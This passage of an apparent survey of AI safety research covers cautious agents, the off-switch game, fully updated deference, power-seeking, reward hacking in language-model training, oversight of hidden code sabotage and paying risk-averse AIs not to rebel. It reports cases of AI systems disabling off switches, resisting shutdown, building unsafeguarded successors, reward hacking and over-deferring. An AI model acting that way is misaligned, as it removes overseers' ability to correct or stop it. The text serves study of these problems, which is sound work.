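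### Computation and the choice of prior

Ebtekar and Cohen base the Golden Handcuffs agent on AIXI, the idealized learner that considers every computable environment. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) notes that AIXI is not computable, so no program can run it exactly. Golden Handcuffs is also not computable, and no program can always determine whether its trigger condition holds. The pessimistic agent can use a smaller class of world-models, but Cohen and Hutter say it is practical only when that class is very simple. The guardrail has to compute probabilities for many theories and search for the most worrying plausible one. Bengio and colleagues suggest training neural networks to estimate these quantities, but an agent might then learn to exploit the networks' errors.

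The prior can also make an agent needlessly cautious. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) describes a "dogmatic prior", under which AIXI is almost sure that it will get zero reward forever if it departs from some arbitrary policy. If that policy earns a reasonable reward, AIXI follows it forever and never learns that the threat was false. The pessimistic agent and Golden Handcuffs deliberately use similar threats to discourage unprecedented actions, but their mentors can show that some of those actions are harmless by taking them first.

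### Beneficial firsts

The safety theorems apply equally to good and bad unprecedented events. The first cure for a disease is as new as the first release of an engineered plague, and the programs for the two events could be equally short. If L is large enough to stop Golden Handcuffs from causing the plague, it may also stop the agent from finding the cure until a mentor finds one. The agent might never complete a task that requires more skill than any mentor has.

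The agent can still surpass its mentors at things they already do, as in the coin example. But nobody has shown how useful either agent would be when β or L is high enough for people to rely on it. In the worst case, the agent would defer almost all the time. Ebtekar and Cohen suggest that more capable or adventurous mentors could help if someone could formally verify that those mentors are safe.

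Caution about new actions also doesn't protect people from dangers that the agent didn't create. If a reactor is about to melt down and only an unprecedented step could prevent it, a sufficiently cautious agent will leave the decision to its mentor, who may be slower or less skilled.

### Trusting the mentor

Safety depends on the mentors never causing the disaster themselves. This is harder than behaving well in ordinary situations, because a mentor must take over in whatever situation the agent has created. A driver who has never had an accident may crash if handed the wheel in the middle of a skid. Cohen and Hutter also warn against relying on a mentor to notice danger and intervene, since people may fail to recognize that a sequence of actions leads to disaster. In their design, the agent decides when to hand over control.

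The mentor doesn't always have to be an expert. Plaut and colleagues cite a 2019 result by Kosoy in which the agent eventually earns the best possible reward, provided the mentor takes only safe actions and has some chance of taking the best one. Kosoy's proof assumes a finite number of situations and hypotheses.

Human mentors are slow and expensive, so designers might replace them with a model that predicts what a trusted person would do, and penalize the agent for straying from the predictions. Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024), in *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do*, prove that this constraint becomes unreliable when the agent is advanced and the model is a Bayesian predictor. In an unfamiliar situation, the predictor assigns some probability to many actions, including some that the person would never take. The agent can then take one of those unacceptable actions and incur only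 a small penalty. They also trained a language model with this constraint and found evidence that the problem is plausibly relevant in practice, though current systems were too weak to show the full failure. They propose avoiding actions that the trusted person *might* not take.

### Successors without the safeguard

The Golden Handcuffs agent plans as if it would never hand over control. Some earlier designs similarly make an agent ignore the effect of its shutdown button, so that it has no reason to protect or disable the button. But the agent may still learn that people will dismantle it if it doesn't stop when they press the button, and it may then try to gain power over them. Ebtekar and Cohen expect their agent to be more robust because its own value estimate triggers the handover, after which a mentor can redirect it or shut it down.

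However, the mentor gains control of only the original agent. If that agent has already created a successor without the safeguard, the mentor may be unable to stop the successor. Creating the first successor could be an unprecedented event, in which case a large enough L would prevent the agent from doing it before a mentor does. But if mentors routinely write and run new programs, the agent could create a successor through actions that all have precedents. The theorem would then protect people only if some short program could tell that successor apart from the mentors' harmless software.

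## Asking people before acting

An agent could describe its plan to someone and wait for an answer, rather than hand control to a mentor and give up the decision altogether. To judge when asking is worthwhile, the agent needs a value distribution, not just a mean. With a bad value of −30, plan B has the same mean as a plan that is certain to be worth 6. One fact about plan B could save the agent from a loss of 30, but nobody could tell it anything useful about the certain plan.

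### What an answer is worth

The value of information is how much an agent can expect to gain by learning something before it chooses. It equals the value of the best choice after each possible answer, averaged over the answers, minus the value of the best choice without an answer.

Without plan A, the only alternative to plan B is to do nothing, which is worth 0. Carrying out plan B at once is worth 6. If a person who knows whether plan B's world would be good can veto the plan, it goes ahead with probability 0.9 and is then always worth 10. A veto leads to 0. Letting the person decide is therefore worth 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × 0 = 9, so the value of information is 9 − 6 = 3.

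The agent should ask only if the expected benefit outweighs the time and effort of asking. If that time and effort count as a loss of 1, asking about plan B is clearly worthwhile. But if the bad case had a probability of 1%, a veto would save only 0.3 on average, and the agent would go ahead without asking. If the bad case had a value of −1000, the agent would ask even at a probability slightly above one in 1,000. So the size of the commenter's "-ALOT" also determines which small risks the agent raises with people.

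### The off-switch game

Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *The Off-Switch Game*, use the same reasoning to explain why an AI might let people switch it off. An agent can rarely achieve its goal once it is off, so an ordinary agent has a reason to disable its switch, even if nobody programmed it to protect itself. In their model, a robot tries to maximize a person's utility but is unsure what that utility is. It has three options:

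- **Act at once**, bypassing the person. This is worth U, which the robot doesn't know.
- **Switch itself off**, which is worth 0.
- **Announce the plan and wait.** The person either lets the robot continue, which is worth U, or switches it off, which is worth 0.

A rational person who knows U lets the robot continue only if U is positive. Let G be the average gain from the good cases, which is the sum of their values weighted by their probabilities. Let L be the average loss from the bad cases, written as a positive number. Then

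- acting is worth G − L
- switching off is worth 0
- waiting is worth G

Waiting is worth L more than acting and G more than switching off, so its advantage over the better of the two is the smaller of L and G. This is positive whenever the robot thinks the plan could be either good or bad. For plan B, G is 9 and L is 3, which gives the same advantage of 3 as before. If the bad value were −1000, L would be 100. The robot would then not act on its own, and waiting would be worth 9 more than switching off.

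The result depends on the person's decision being evidence about U. If lightning switched the robot off half the time, regardless of the plan's value, waiting would be worth only 3 and the robot would do better to act. A robot that is certain of U has nothing to learn from the person's decision, so any chance that the person will choose wrongly gives it a reason not to wait. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game (2025)* proves that when the person reasons imperfectly, the robot leaves its switch enabled only if it is uncertain.

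### Human error and private information

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car that takes an unaccompanied toddler to preschool. The car has fairly good information about what it should do and the toddler doesn't, so it would be irresponsible to give the toddler an off switch.

A simple way to model mistakes is to assume that the person decides wrongly with probability e, whether the plan is good or bad. Waiting is then worth (1 − e) × G − e × L. For plan B with a bad value of −30, this is 9 − 12e, so waiting is better than acting if e is below 25%.

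| Bad case | Value of acting | Value of waiting for a perfect judge | Error rate at which waiting stops paying | What the robot does above that rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −30, probability 10% | 6 | 9 | 25% | Acts |
| −30, probability 1% | 9.6 | 9.9 | 2.9% | Acts |
| −1000, probability 10% | −91 | 9 | 8.3% | Switches itself off |

In the second row, the robot is so confident that it would overrule a person who is right 95% of the time. In the third row, one mistaken approval would do so much harm that the robot chooses not to ask an unreliable judge.

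In the published model, the person makes fewer mistakes when more is at stake, and lets the plan go ahead with probability 1/(1 + exp(−U/β)). A higher β means a less reliable person. If the robot's belief about U is a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ, the advantage of waiting is

σ² × (average slope of the approval curve) − |μ| × P(the person overrules the robot)

The slope measures how much the chance of approval rises as the plan gets better. The second term is what the robot would lose if the person overruled it at random. The robot therefore has more reason to wait when it is less certain of the plan's value, or when the person's approval follows that value more closely.

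In simulations by Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, the robot was most useful when its uncertainty matched the evidence. Making it more uncertain than that gave it more reason to wait but reduced the value it produced, and the loss was greater when it had more actions to choose from. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) also finds that a robot can be so uncertain, and ask so often, that it is of little use.

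Even a perfectly rational person may lack information. A robot may have read a sensor log showing that a repair is safe, while the person sees only a robot about to cut a cable. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game (2024)* proves that when each side sees only part of the situation, the robot can have a reason to disable its off switch even if the person reasons perfectly. *Human Control (2023)* gives conditions that guarantee obedience in assistance games, where an agent tries to maximize a reward that only the person knows. Two of the conditions are that the agent knows what the person has observed and that the person never requests a shutdown when continuing would be better.

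### Choosing which questions to ask

An agent that asks about the reward function itself can use the answer in many later decisions, whereas a veto applies to only one plan. *Risk-Averse Batch Active Inverse Reward Design* (Liampas, 2023) combines such questions with a cautious planner. The method builds on inverse reward design, in which a robot treats a written reward as evidence about the intended one.

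The robot moves through 12-by-12 grids in which each cell has several numerical features, and the reward for a cell is a weighted sum of them. At first, it considers all the candidate weights equally likely. It then repeats three steps:

1. It assembles a small set of candidate reward functions, chosen so that the answer should reduce its uncertainty as much as possible.
2. For each grid in a batch, the person picks the function in the set that leads to the best behavior there.
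3. The robot updates its probabilities by Bayes' rule after each answer.

In the meantime, the robot plans cautiously by sampling reward functions from its current distribution and scoring each cell with either the worst-case rule or a variance penalty.

An earlier method asked all its questions about a single grid. In Liampas's test, it came close to the best performance after about 50 questions but never fully identified the true reward, because one grid didn't show the effect of every feature. In its basic form, the batch method identified the reward exactly after 30 answers. It needed 15 with more batches and 10 with larger batches. When Liampas introduced new features with each batch, the robot needed about 40 answers.

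Of the four cautious planners tested, the best subtracted the variance from the mean, with a multiplier of 1. It chose more predictable routes than a planner that used only the mean, but earned much less until the robot was nearly sure of the reward. Some planners stayed near the starting cell and ignored the goal, a problem Liampas calls "blindness to success". With a large enough penalty on variance, a robot could prefer a harmful action with a certain reward to a helpful one with an uncertain reward.

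These numbers probably understate how much help a robot would need from real people, because the answers came from a program that knew the true reward function. People would have to judge unfamiliar reward functions without knowing the correct one. When Liampas tried asking for one answer per batch instead of one per grid, the robot's distribution never settled on a single reward function.

### Asking as a defense against Goodhart's law

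Demski worried that an agent that averages over hypotheses will find a plan that scores very well under most of them and terribly under the true one. One reply is that the agent would ask about such a plan before carrying it out. If the plan would lose 1,000 under a hypothesis with a probability of 1%, an informed veto prevents an average loss of 10, which is more than the agent loses by asking most questions. The agent would therefore ask whenever a plan is very bad under any plausible hypothesis, and would act without asking only on plans that are acceptable under all of them.

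This defense doesn't strictly require realizability. The agent's hypotheses can all be wrong, as long as at least one of them rules out every plan that people's real values would rule out and has enough weight to make the agent ask.

Demski replies that questions eventually stop helping. Some of the remaining hypotheses may predict the same answers to every question the agent could ask and disagree only about plans that nobody can evaluate. The agent then has to maximize the average across hypotheses after all, and the majority can outweigh a hypothesis that rates the chosen plan as bad. The agent also can't spend unlimited resources settling ever-finer details of what people want.

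Plan B is a plan of this kind, because surveys miss its possible flaw. If the person relies on the same surveys, they approve the plan whether or not it has the flaw, so waiting is worth 6, the same as acting. If the person instead notices an existing flaw with probability d and never rejects a good plan, waiting is worth 6 + 3d, so asking helps a little even when d is small. If the flaw would make the plan worth −1000, waiting is worth 9 − 100 × (1 − d), which is better than doing nothing only if d is above 91%.

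Asking people is less reliable when the agent searches over many plans. People veto the plans with obvious flaws, so the remaining plans tend to have flaws that are hard to see. In *Does Bayes Beat Goodhart?*, Demski suspects that representing uncertainty about value, however carefully, makes only a limited amount of optimization safe, and that greater certainty about value should allow more. A quantilizer could apply this idea by choosing from a smaller top fraction of plans as it learns. A designer could also forbid any plan with more than, for example, a 5% chance of falling below some minimum value. This rule would block such a plan even if everyone the agent asked approved it, but the percentage and the minimum would both be arbitrary.

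### Fully updated deference

In the off-switch game, the robot's only source of information is what the person does with the switch. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that a robot with another source might disable the switch, learn what it needs, and then decide. For example, if the person judging plan B is wrong 10% of the time, waiting has an expected value of 7.8. If the robot could find out for itself whether the plan is good, disabling the switch and investigating would have an expected value of 8.5, after subtracting 0.5 for the investigation.

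Eliezer Yudkowsky's organization, MIRI, raised a general version of this problem under the name "fully updated deference". The target was the work on assistance games at Stuart Russell's research center at Berkeley. The argument runs as follows:

1. An AI that is unsure of its goal accepts shutdown because people know something about the goal that it doesn't.
2. It can learn the same thing by studying people.
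3. Once it has learned all it can, the doubt that remains averages out, and the AI acts as if it had one fixed utility function.
4. A capable AI can foresee this. It therefore has a reason to avoid shutdown now, so that it can pursue the goal later with better information.

A designer can't solve this by making the AI believe that human behavior reveals nothing about its goal, because the AI would then have no reason to defer to people either. And if people could do reasonably well under all the remaining hypotheses, a more capable AI could probably do better.

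*CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference (2022)*, an explanation for general readers, describes a hypothetical AI that plans to fill the universe with paperclips in humans' favorite color. It is uncertain only about the color. It has a reason to ask people about colors, but it would learn nothing from their objections to paperclips, because all its hypotheses assume that it should make paperclips.

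Defenders of assistance games reply that this AI's real fault is its prior. If the true values are among its hypotheses and it learns correctly, it will stop deferring only when it knows what people want. Shutting it down would then be a mistake by people's own standards. They add that the AI may take a long time to learn everything it can, and that its uncertainty would be useful during that time.

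This reply narrows the objection but doesn't remove it. People want an off switch mainly in case the designers got something wrong, and they could get the prior wrong too. If every hypothesis in the prior shares an error, being uncertain among them can't protect against it.

### When the robot's model contains a mistake

Carey (2017), in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, shows how a small programming error can have this effect. A robot can take a safe action worth 1 or a risky action worth 2 in one situation and −50 in another. The two situations are equally likely. There is a 10% chance that a programmer has made a sign error, which makes the robot believe the risky action is worth +54 in the second situation. The robot then prefers the risky action in both situations.

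The error and the bad situation occur together in 5% of cases. The loss of 50 in those cases lowers the game's average value by 2.5, and no other case is worth more than 2, so the average is negative whatever the person orders. Adding an off switch doesn't help, because switching off is never the best action according to the faulty reward function. The robot therefore treats an instruction to switch off as a human mistake and continues.

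Hard-coding the robot to obey the switch raises the average to 0.9. The person orders the safe action and switches off any robot that takes the risky one. But if the faulty robot can find a route that avoids the switch, it takes that route and the loss returns. Carey also considers paying the robot to shut down:

- A large reward makes the robot shut down even when it is working properly, so it produces nothing.
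- A reward equal to what the robot expects to earn by continuing works if avoiding the switch has a small cost. It fails if the robot can gain anything by avoiding the switch, for example by using the switch's parts for something else.

The off-switch theorem doesn't cover these cases because it assumes that the robot's beliefs about the person's reward are correct. One proposed safeguard has the robot obey every order for a trial period while it checks how well its model predicts the orders. If the predictions are poor, it keeps obeying after the trial. Carey replies that some errors would pass this test. Suppose the robot's software can't distinguish a good action from a bad one and records both under the same name. Its predictions will look perfect as long as the person always orders the good action. After the trial, the robot may perform the bad one.

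Carey concludes that a shutdown mechanism shouldn't depend on the entire prior and reward function being free of errors. He would prefer a small module that engineers can verify separately, in a system that has no incentive to remove it. He thinks this design is feasible for agents that learn values.

### Uncertainty as a reason to seek power

An agent that expects to learn its goal later benefits from keeping its options open. Turner, Saxena and Tadepalli (2022), in *Formalizing the Problem of Side Effect Regularization*, study an agent that has a distribution over reward functions and learns the true one at some later time t. They prove that the expected value of its behavior until then is

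(1 − γ) × E[R̄(s₀) + γR̄(s₁) + … + γᵗR̄(sₜ)] + E[γᵗ⁺¹ × POWER(sₜ)]

where sᵢ is the state of the world at step i, R̄ is the average of the possible rewards, and γ discounts later rewards, as before. POWER measures how well the agent could do from a given state, on average, once it knew the true reward. The first term is the familiar mean. The second gives the agent a reason to be in a position from which it could pursue many different goals.

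For example, a robot stands in a corridor with three rooms, and it can't leave a room once it enters. One room gives a reward of 1 at every step, the others give nothing, and each is equally likely to be the one with the reward. With γ = 0.9, entering a room immediately is worth 0.3 on the formula's scale. If the robot will learn which room has the reward after one step, waiting is worth 0.81. If it won't learn this for 50 steps, waiting is worth less than 0.01, and the robot should guess. Being switched off is worth 0, because it rules out all three rooms.

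Turner and colleagues warn that an agent that shares the world with people might prevent them from correcting it. Their theorem doesn't prove that it would, because in their model the correction arrives whatever the agent does. But an agent could gain by keeping itself running against people's wishes if it can learn without their cooperation and expects to do more good in the future than they think it will.

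*Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power (2019)* gives a related result for agents that know their reward. In many environments, most ways of assigning the same rewards to different states make it best to keep options open and avoid shutdown. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, doubts that this implies a catastrophe. Power in this sense is only the ability to achieve one's goals, which might include helping people. Thorstad also points out that designers could replace the single "off" state with a large network of harmless states that the agent can never leave. By the same counting argument, entering the network would then be optimal for most rewards. An advanced agent would presumably see little difference between the network and being off, but if so, we can infer little from counting states about how it would treat an off switch.

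Thorstad further objects that shuffling an agent's rewards doesn't tell us what it will do with the rewards it has. This objection is weaker for an agent with a value distribution, because the possible rewards in the formula are the agent's own hypotheses. If all of these hypotheses include a heavy penalty for overriding people, the first term can outweigh the benefit of keeping options open.

Keeping options open can also make an agent less destructive. *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (Turner, 2022) describes attainable utility preservation, a method that penalizes an agent for changing its ability to pursue a set of randomly chosen goals. The hope is that the agent will then also remain able to pursue the right goal. The penalty applies to gains in ability as well as losses, so it also discourages the agent from acquiring power.

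Turner and colleagues tested this method in two small grids. In one, the agent could reach its target faster by pushing a box irreversibly into a corner, and in the other, by bumping into a person. They measured how well the agent would do if someone told it the true goal after ten steps. Across 1,000 random goals, it did better than an ordinary agent on 78% of them in the box grid but on only 49% in the other. It did much better in both grids when the true goal was to reach the target without the side effect.

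## Caution in the training of language models

Developers already train language models on an estimate of what people want. The estimate is usually a single number for each response, and the training treats it as correct. Researchers have tried to make this process more cautious, either by lowering rewards that may be wrong or by making the model itself risk-averse.

### From comparisons to a reward

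*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026) describes the usual procedure, in which people see two responses to the same prompt and pick the better one. In an example from a public dataset, someone asks who the president of South Africa is. One model answers "Jacob Zuma", while another names Cyril Ramaphosa and suggests checking a recent source. The person prefers the second answer.

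The reward model is usually a language model whose last layer outputs a score r instead of a word. Developers fit it to many such choices, on the assumption that

P(a person prefers y to y′) = 1 / (1 + exp(−[r(y) − r(y′)]))

A lead of 1 point means people prefer the response 73% of the time, and a lead of 3 points means 95%. Only differences matter, so the scores would fit people's choices equally well if 50 were added to each. The zero point is therefore arbitrary, as it was in inverse reward design.

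The formula also treats all the people who compare responses as if they shared one set of preferences. If 60% of them slightly prefer one response and 40% find it appalling, the reward model scores it about 0.4 higher than the other. The gap would be the same if the 40% barely cared. A possible bad tail is therefore missing from the comparisons before anyone chooses a decision rule.

In the next stage, developers adjust the language model to maximize

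E[r(y)] − τ × KL(π‖π_ref)

π is the model in training, π_ref is a copy from before this stage, and the KL divergence measures how far π has moved from π_ref. The number τ sets how strongly the objective penalizes that divergence. The best possible π gives each response y a probability proportional to π_ref(y) × exp(r(y)/τ).

Because of this exponential, an error in the reward can make a rare bad response common. Suppose τ is 1 and the original model gives a certain bad response once in a million tries. If the reward model scores it 14 points above everything else, the optimized model gives that response about 55% of the time. Subtracting 5 points to account for uncertainty in the score would cut this to under 1%.

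### Ensembles and their shared errors

An ordinary reward model doesn't indicate which of its scores are doubtful. Hahami and colleagues list several ways to estimate this uncertainty. Developers can train several separate reward models, called an ensemble, and measure how much their scores differ. They can put a probability distribution over the weights of a single model's last layer, which produces a bell curve of rewards for each response with little extra computation. Or they can train a model to predict quantiles, such as the level that only a tenth of the plausible rewards fall below. Unlike a bell curve, quantiles can capture a lopsided distribution like plan B's.

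All of these methods depend on the labels. Training usually uses only which response people preferred, so it treats a 51% preference the same as a 99% preference. Hahami and colleagues recommend keeping people's stated confidence and training on that, which improves calibration.

Ensembles were the first of these methods to get much attention. In 2023, Gao and colleagues used a stronger "gold" reward model in place of people's real judgments. As training continued, the ordinary reward model's score and the gold score diverged. Later that year, Coste and colleagues tried to fix this with ensembles of three to ten reward models. They compared using the mean score, the lowest score, and the mean minus a multiple of the variance. The last two rules, which are pessimistic, reduced reward hacking. Eisenstein and colleagues reached a similar conclusion that year, both for reinforcement learning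 and for best-of-N selection, which draws N responses and keeps the one with the highest reward. But they found that the members of an ensemble can make the same mistakes.

Suppose each ensemble member's error is the sum of a part that all members share and an independent part with a standard deviation of 1. If the shared error on a response is +5, five members will each overrate it by about 5 points but disagree no more than usual, so a variance penalty will subtract only the usual amount. Even the lowest of the five scores will be about 3.8 points too high on average. Adding more members would not reveal the shared error. Members can acquire shared errors by learning from the same comparisons, and some ensembles save compute by sharing everything except the last layer.

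Later comparisons don't show that one rule is best. In *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF*, Miao, Ding and colleagues (2025) tested their own reward model against ensembles that used the mean score and ensembles that used the lowest, with GPT-4 choosing the better response. On prompts that call for helpfulness, with Llama2-7B as the language model, their reward model won 49% of comparisons against the mean and 44% against the lowest score, so the lowest score was the stronger opponent. With Mistral-7B, the mean was stronger, as their reward model won 40% against the mean and 56% against the lowest score. Eisenstein and colleagues had also found that the lowest score can do worse than the mean when an ensemble is small or its members are too alike.

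### Errors with a heavy tail

The KL penalty is meant to limit the damage from errors that no ensemble detects. How well it does this depends on how often very large errors occur. A distribution has a heavy tail if probability falls only slowly as values become more extreme.

Suppose the reward for the original model's responses has an error larger than t with probability 1/t². An error of at least a million then occurs once in a trillion responses. If training raises the chance of such a response to one in 1,000, the average reward rises by about 1,000 points or more, yet the KL divergence is only about 0.02. If training instead produces errors of ten billion with a chance of one in 100,000, the average rises by about 100,000 points and the divergence is only about 0.0003. Because the gain grows as the penalty shrinks, no setting of τ rules out such policies.

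The penalty works when the errors have a lighter tail. For example, if errors exceed t with probability exp(−t), a divergence of 0.02 can raise the average error by only about 0.2 points.

"Catastrophic Goodhart" (2024) shows that when reward errors are heavy-tailed, some policies earn an arbitrarily high reward while staying arbitrarily close to the original model in KL divergence, yet are no more useful than that model. Suppose 999 responses in 1,000 are as good as before. If the remaining one is useless, people lose little, but if it has a value of −1,000,000, it lowers the average by about 1,000. The KL penalty limits how much the probabilities of responses change, regardless of how bad the responses are.

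The theorem is about which policies exist, and a particular training run might not find one. It also doesn't apply to a reward with a fixed upper limit, because such a reward can't have arbitrarily large errors.

Best-of-N selection has a related weakness. If true value and error are independent and only the error has a heavy tail, a high enough score is almost entirely error, and selecting for high scores eventually brings no improvement in true value. If true value has the heavier tail, stronger selection keeps finding better responses. Independence is unrealistic, though, and without some assumption about how value and error are related, almost any outcome is possible. An agent that knew errors had the heavier tail could still protect itself with the remedy for the optimizer's curse, shrinking an extremely high score almost back to the typical value.

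### Penalizing unfamiliar responses

Extreme scores often belong to unusual responses, so novelty can serve as a warning. Yu, Wu and Block (2026) apply this idea to best-of-N selection in *From Curiosity to Caution*. They train a small network to reproduce the reward model's internal features on ordinary responses. The network's error is larger on unfamiliar kinds of response, so they subtract a multiple of that error from each response's reward and keep the response with the highest result.

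They used Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, a small language model, with N as high as 512. The novelty network learned only from answers to grade-school math problems, but they also tested it on harder mathematics and on a varied set of reasoning tasks. Each cell in the table gives the best accuracy at any N, followed by the accuracy at N = 512:

| Test | Reward only | Reward minus novelty | Least novel response |
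|---|---|---|---|
| Grade-school math | 79.3%, 71.5% | 82.6%, 81.1% | 81.3%, 80.3% |
| Harder math | 11.5%, 8.5% | 12.3%, 10.1% | 13.6%, 11.9% |
| Varied reasoning | 17.3%, 1.7% | 18.5%, 11.0% | 22.9%, 22.1% |

The penalty did not reduce accuracy, and it prevented much of the decline at high N. On the two harder tests, however, the reward model had become so unreliable that using it made the choice worse. The best rule there ignored the reward and picked the most typical response, which is closer to imitation than to weighing different views of what is valuable.

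In the experiment, the reward model ranked a long, wrong answer to a laundry problem first out of 1,000, and adding the penalty dropped it to 996th. For another problem, the penalty raised a short, correct answer from 976th to first. The wrong answer also ignored the required format, which probably made it unfamiliar to the network. A wrong answer in the right format might be familiar enough to avoid the penalty.

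The choice of features also matters. When the network learned to reproduce random features instead of the reward model's own, accuracy on grade-school math at N = 512 never rose above 75%. A more powerful network reproduced the features more accurately but gave slightly worse results than a simple one, because it was also accurate on strange responses.

Yu and colleagues expect the method to carry over to safety, but their experiments measure only whether answers to reasoning problems are right or wrong, so the worst possible outcome is a wrong answer.

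Miao and colleagues penalize unusual responses during training rather than afterward. Their reward model compresses each response into a short numerical summary. It learns to keep the information that predicts people's choices and discard the rest, so it relies less on accidental features such as length. They measure how far each summary lies from the summaries of the original model's responses, and subtract a multiple of that distance from the reward. They prove that this penalty is equivalent to a form of pessimism within the space of summaries.

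In tests with four language models of seven or eight billion parameters, the responses that GPT-4 identified as reward hacking did lie unusually far away. GPT-4 also compared the full method's responses with those from ordinary training. With Mistral-7B, the full method won 81% of comparisons on helpfulness and lost 8% against ordinary training without a KL penalty. Against ordinary training with the penalty, which is a fairer comparison, the full method won 34% and lost 27% on prompts about harmful requests with Qwen2.5-7B. Without the distance term, it won 30% and lost 38%.

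By this measure, caution improved performance. But GPT-4's preference is another proxy, and GPT-4 may miss some of the same flaws that the reward model misses. The prompts about harmful requests are more relevant to safety than math problems are, but they still test the quality of individual answers.

### Discounting rewards that people dispute

Singha (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking*, combines disagreement among models with disagreement among people. The agent scores an action by

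J = μ / (1 + λ(ασₘ + βσₕ))

where μ is the average of several estimates of the action's value, σₘ is how much those estimates differ, and σₕ is how much people's ratings differ. The other symbols are weights that the designer chooses.

Singha tested the method on grids and simulated robots, not on language models. Some grid squares were traps that gave a reward but were bad by the true objective. In the last 100 episodes on a 10-by-10 grid, a standard learner visited traps about 4,290 times and the cautious agent 274 times, or 93.6% fewer. The cautious agent collected a reward of 1.2, compared with 166 for the standard learner. This gap is hard to interpret as worse performance, since the traps supplied much of the standard learner's reward. A separate grid test also measured the true return, which improved from −19.8 to −4.0 but remained negative.

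In that test, measuring uncertainty helped little unless the agent also used it to choose actions. An ordinary agent visited traps about 16 times per episode, and one that estimated both kinds of disagreement but ignored them when choosing actions still visited 13.5 times. Discounting for disagreement among the value estimates reduced the visits to 4 per episode, and discounting for both kinds reduced them to about zero.

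The traps were unusually easy to recognize, however. Singha simulated the human ratings with three programs and made one of them rate the traps erratically, which gave the agent a reason to doubt them. If all three programs had confidently approved of the traps, the human part of the signal would have disappeared.

Dividing by uncertainty also goes wrong when values are negative. Suppose one action has an average of −30 and a denominator of 1, because there is no disagreement about it, while another has an average of −100 and a denominator of 5. Their scores are −30 and −20, so the agent picks the second, even though its average is worse. Singha proves that uncertainty lowers the score only when the average is positive. Like the worst-case planner, the method needs a meaningful zero point. It is least reliable for the disasters that a bad tail is meant to represent.

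### Holding harm to a chosen rate

With the methods so far, the designer has to guess how strong the penalty should be. In *Risk-Conditioned Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models*, Liu, Wu and colleagues (2026) use the tail-average rule to train a single language model whose aversion to rare, harmful outputs users can adjust each time they run it. Earlier methods needed a separate model for each level of aversion.

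Overman and Bayati (2026), in *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, adjust the penalty automatically as an agent works. Several weaker overseers score each action, and the agent chooses the action a with the highest

U(a) − λ × Σᵢ |qᵢ(a) − qᵢ(a₀)|

Here U is the agent's own score, qᵢ is the score from overseer i, and a₀ is a fallback action that does no harm. The penalty resembles attainable utility preservation in that it counts both increases and decreases. An action that every overseer scores much higher than the fallback therefore gets a large penalty too.

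After each choice, the controller observes a loss ℓ between 0 and 1 and replaces λ with λ + η(ℓ − α). The number α is the average loss that the designer will tolerate, and η sets the size of each adjustment. Overman and Bayati prove that after t + 1 choices

average loss ≤ α + [(λ̄ − λ₀)/η + 1] / (t + 1)

where λ₀ is the starting penalty and λ̄ is a level at which the agent always chooses the fallback. The bound holds even if an adversary picks the situations.

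The researchers tested the method on 300 real programming problems. For each one, Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote a thorough, a medium and a minimal patch, with the minimal patch as the fallback. About half the time, they told it to hide a security flaw in the thorough patch. The overseers were ten runs of a weaker model, Claude Haiku 4.5, and each received the patch and four random files.

| Tolerated rate of flawed patches | Actual rate | Problems solved |
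|---|---|---|
| None: always use the minimal patch | 0% | 12.0% |
| 1% | 1.3% | 13.0% |
| 5% | 5.0% | 14.3% |
| 10% | 9.7% | 15.3% |
| 25% | 21.0% | 19.7% |
| No oversight | 55.0% | 29.0% |

The controller kept the rate near its target, but the agent solved far fewer problems. At 5%, it solved about half as many as it did without oversight, and only slightly more than it would have by always using the minimal patch.

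Caution reduced performance less in a text adventure in which players can lie, steal and hurt others. An agent without oversight committed avoidable violations at a rate of 21.5%. With a target rate of 15%, the actual rate was 12.7%, and the agent earned about the same reward. With a target of 5%, the actual rate was 6.2%, and the average reward fell from 54 to 39.5.

Hidden sabotage is a more serious test than answer quality, but the method controls how often harm occurs and counts every flawed patch equally, whatever damage the flaw could do. It also adjusts in response to harm that has already happened. In the programming test, η was 0.3, so at a target of 5%, each sound patch lowers λ by 0.015 and each flawed one raises it by 0.285. Nineteen sound patches therefore cancel the effect of one flawed patch, and the agent grows less cautious if the record stays clean. That is reasonable for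 mistakes people can repair, but Overman and Bayati consider the method less suitable for extremely rare catastrophes and recommend adding checks on individual actions.

### A dislike of gambles

In all these methods, something outside the model lowers the score of risky choices. Forethought's *Risk-Averse AIs* (2026) proposes training the AI itself to dislike gambles over resources such as money and computing power. An AI with wealth w would ideally have the utility

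u(w) = 1 − exp(−aw)

where wealth includes the present value of future payments, and a larger a means more risk aversion. Each extra dollar adds less utility than the one before, and no amount of wealth raises utility above 1.

With a = 0.01, a sure $40 has a utility of 0.330. An even chance of $100 or nothing has an expected utility of 0.316. The AI takes the $40, although the gamble pays $50 on average. It would take the gamble if a were below about 0.008.

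This aversion is independent of doubt about what is good. An AI could be certain that only paperclips matter and still prefer a small, sure supply of them to a gamble on a vast one. An AI certain that plan B's world was good would have no reason to worry about the hidden flaw. Conversely, the AI in the original comment doubts whether a world is good but averages over the possibilities.

The purpose of the proposal is to make a misaligned AI cheap to bargain with. Suppose an AI thinks a rebellion would succeed with probability p and give it practically unlimited wealth, while failure would leave it with nothing. People offer it x dollars to cooperate, and it believes they will pay with probability c. Rebellion has an expected utility of about p, so the AI cooperates if c × (1 − exp(−ax)) exceeds p. Solving for x gives

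x > −(1/a) × ln(1 − p/c)

If a = 0.01 and the AI gives rebellion an even chance, the necessary offer depends on how far it trusts people to pay:

| AI's probability that people will pay | Smallest sufficient offer |
|---|---|
| 50% or less | No amount is enough |
| 50.1% | $622 |
| 51% | $394 |
| 60% | $180 |
| 90% | $82 |

An AI without risk aversion would want about 98% of the universe's resources at a trust level of 51%. For the risk-averse AI, $394 equals a wage of about ten cents a day if it discounts future payments at 10% a year. Forethought recommends paying much more than the minimum, partly to allow for misjudging the AI and partly because AIs may have interests that matter morally.

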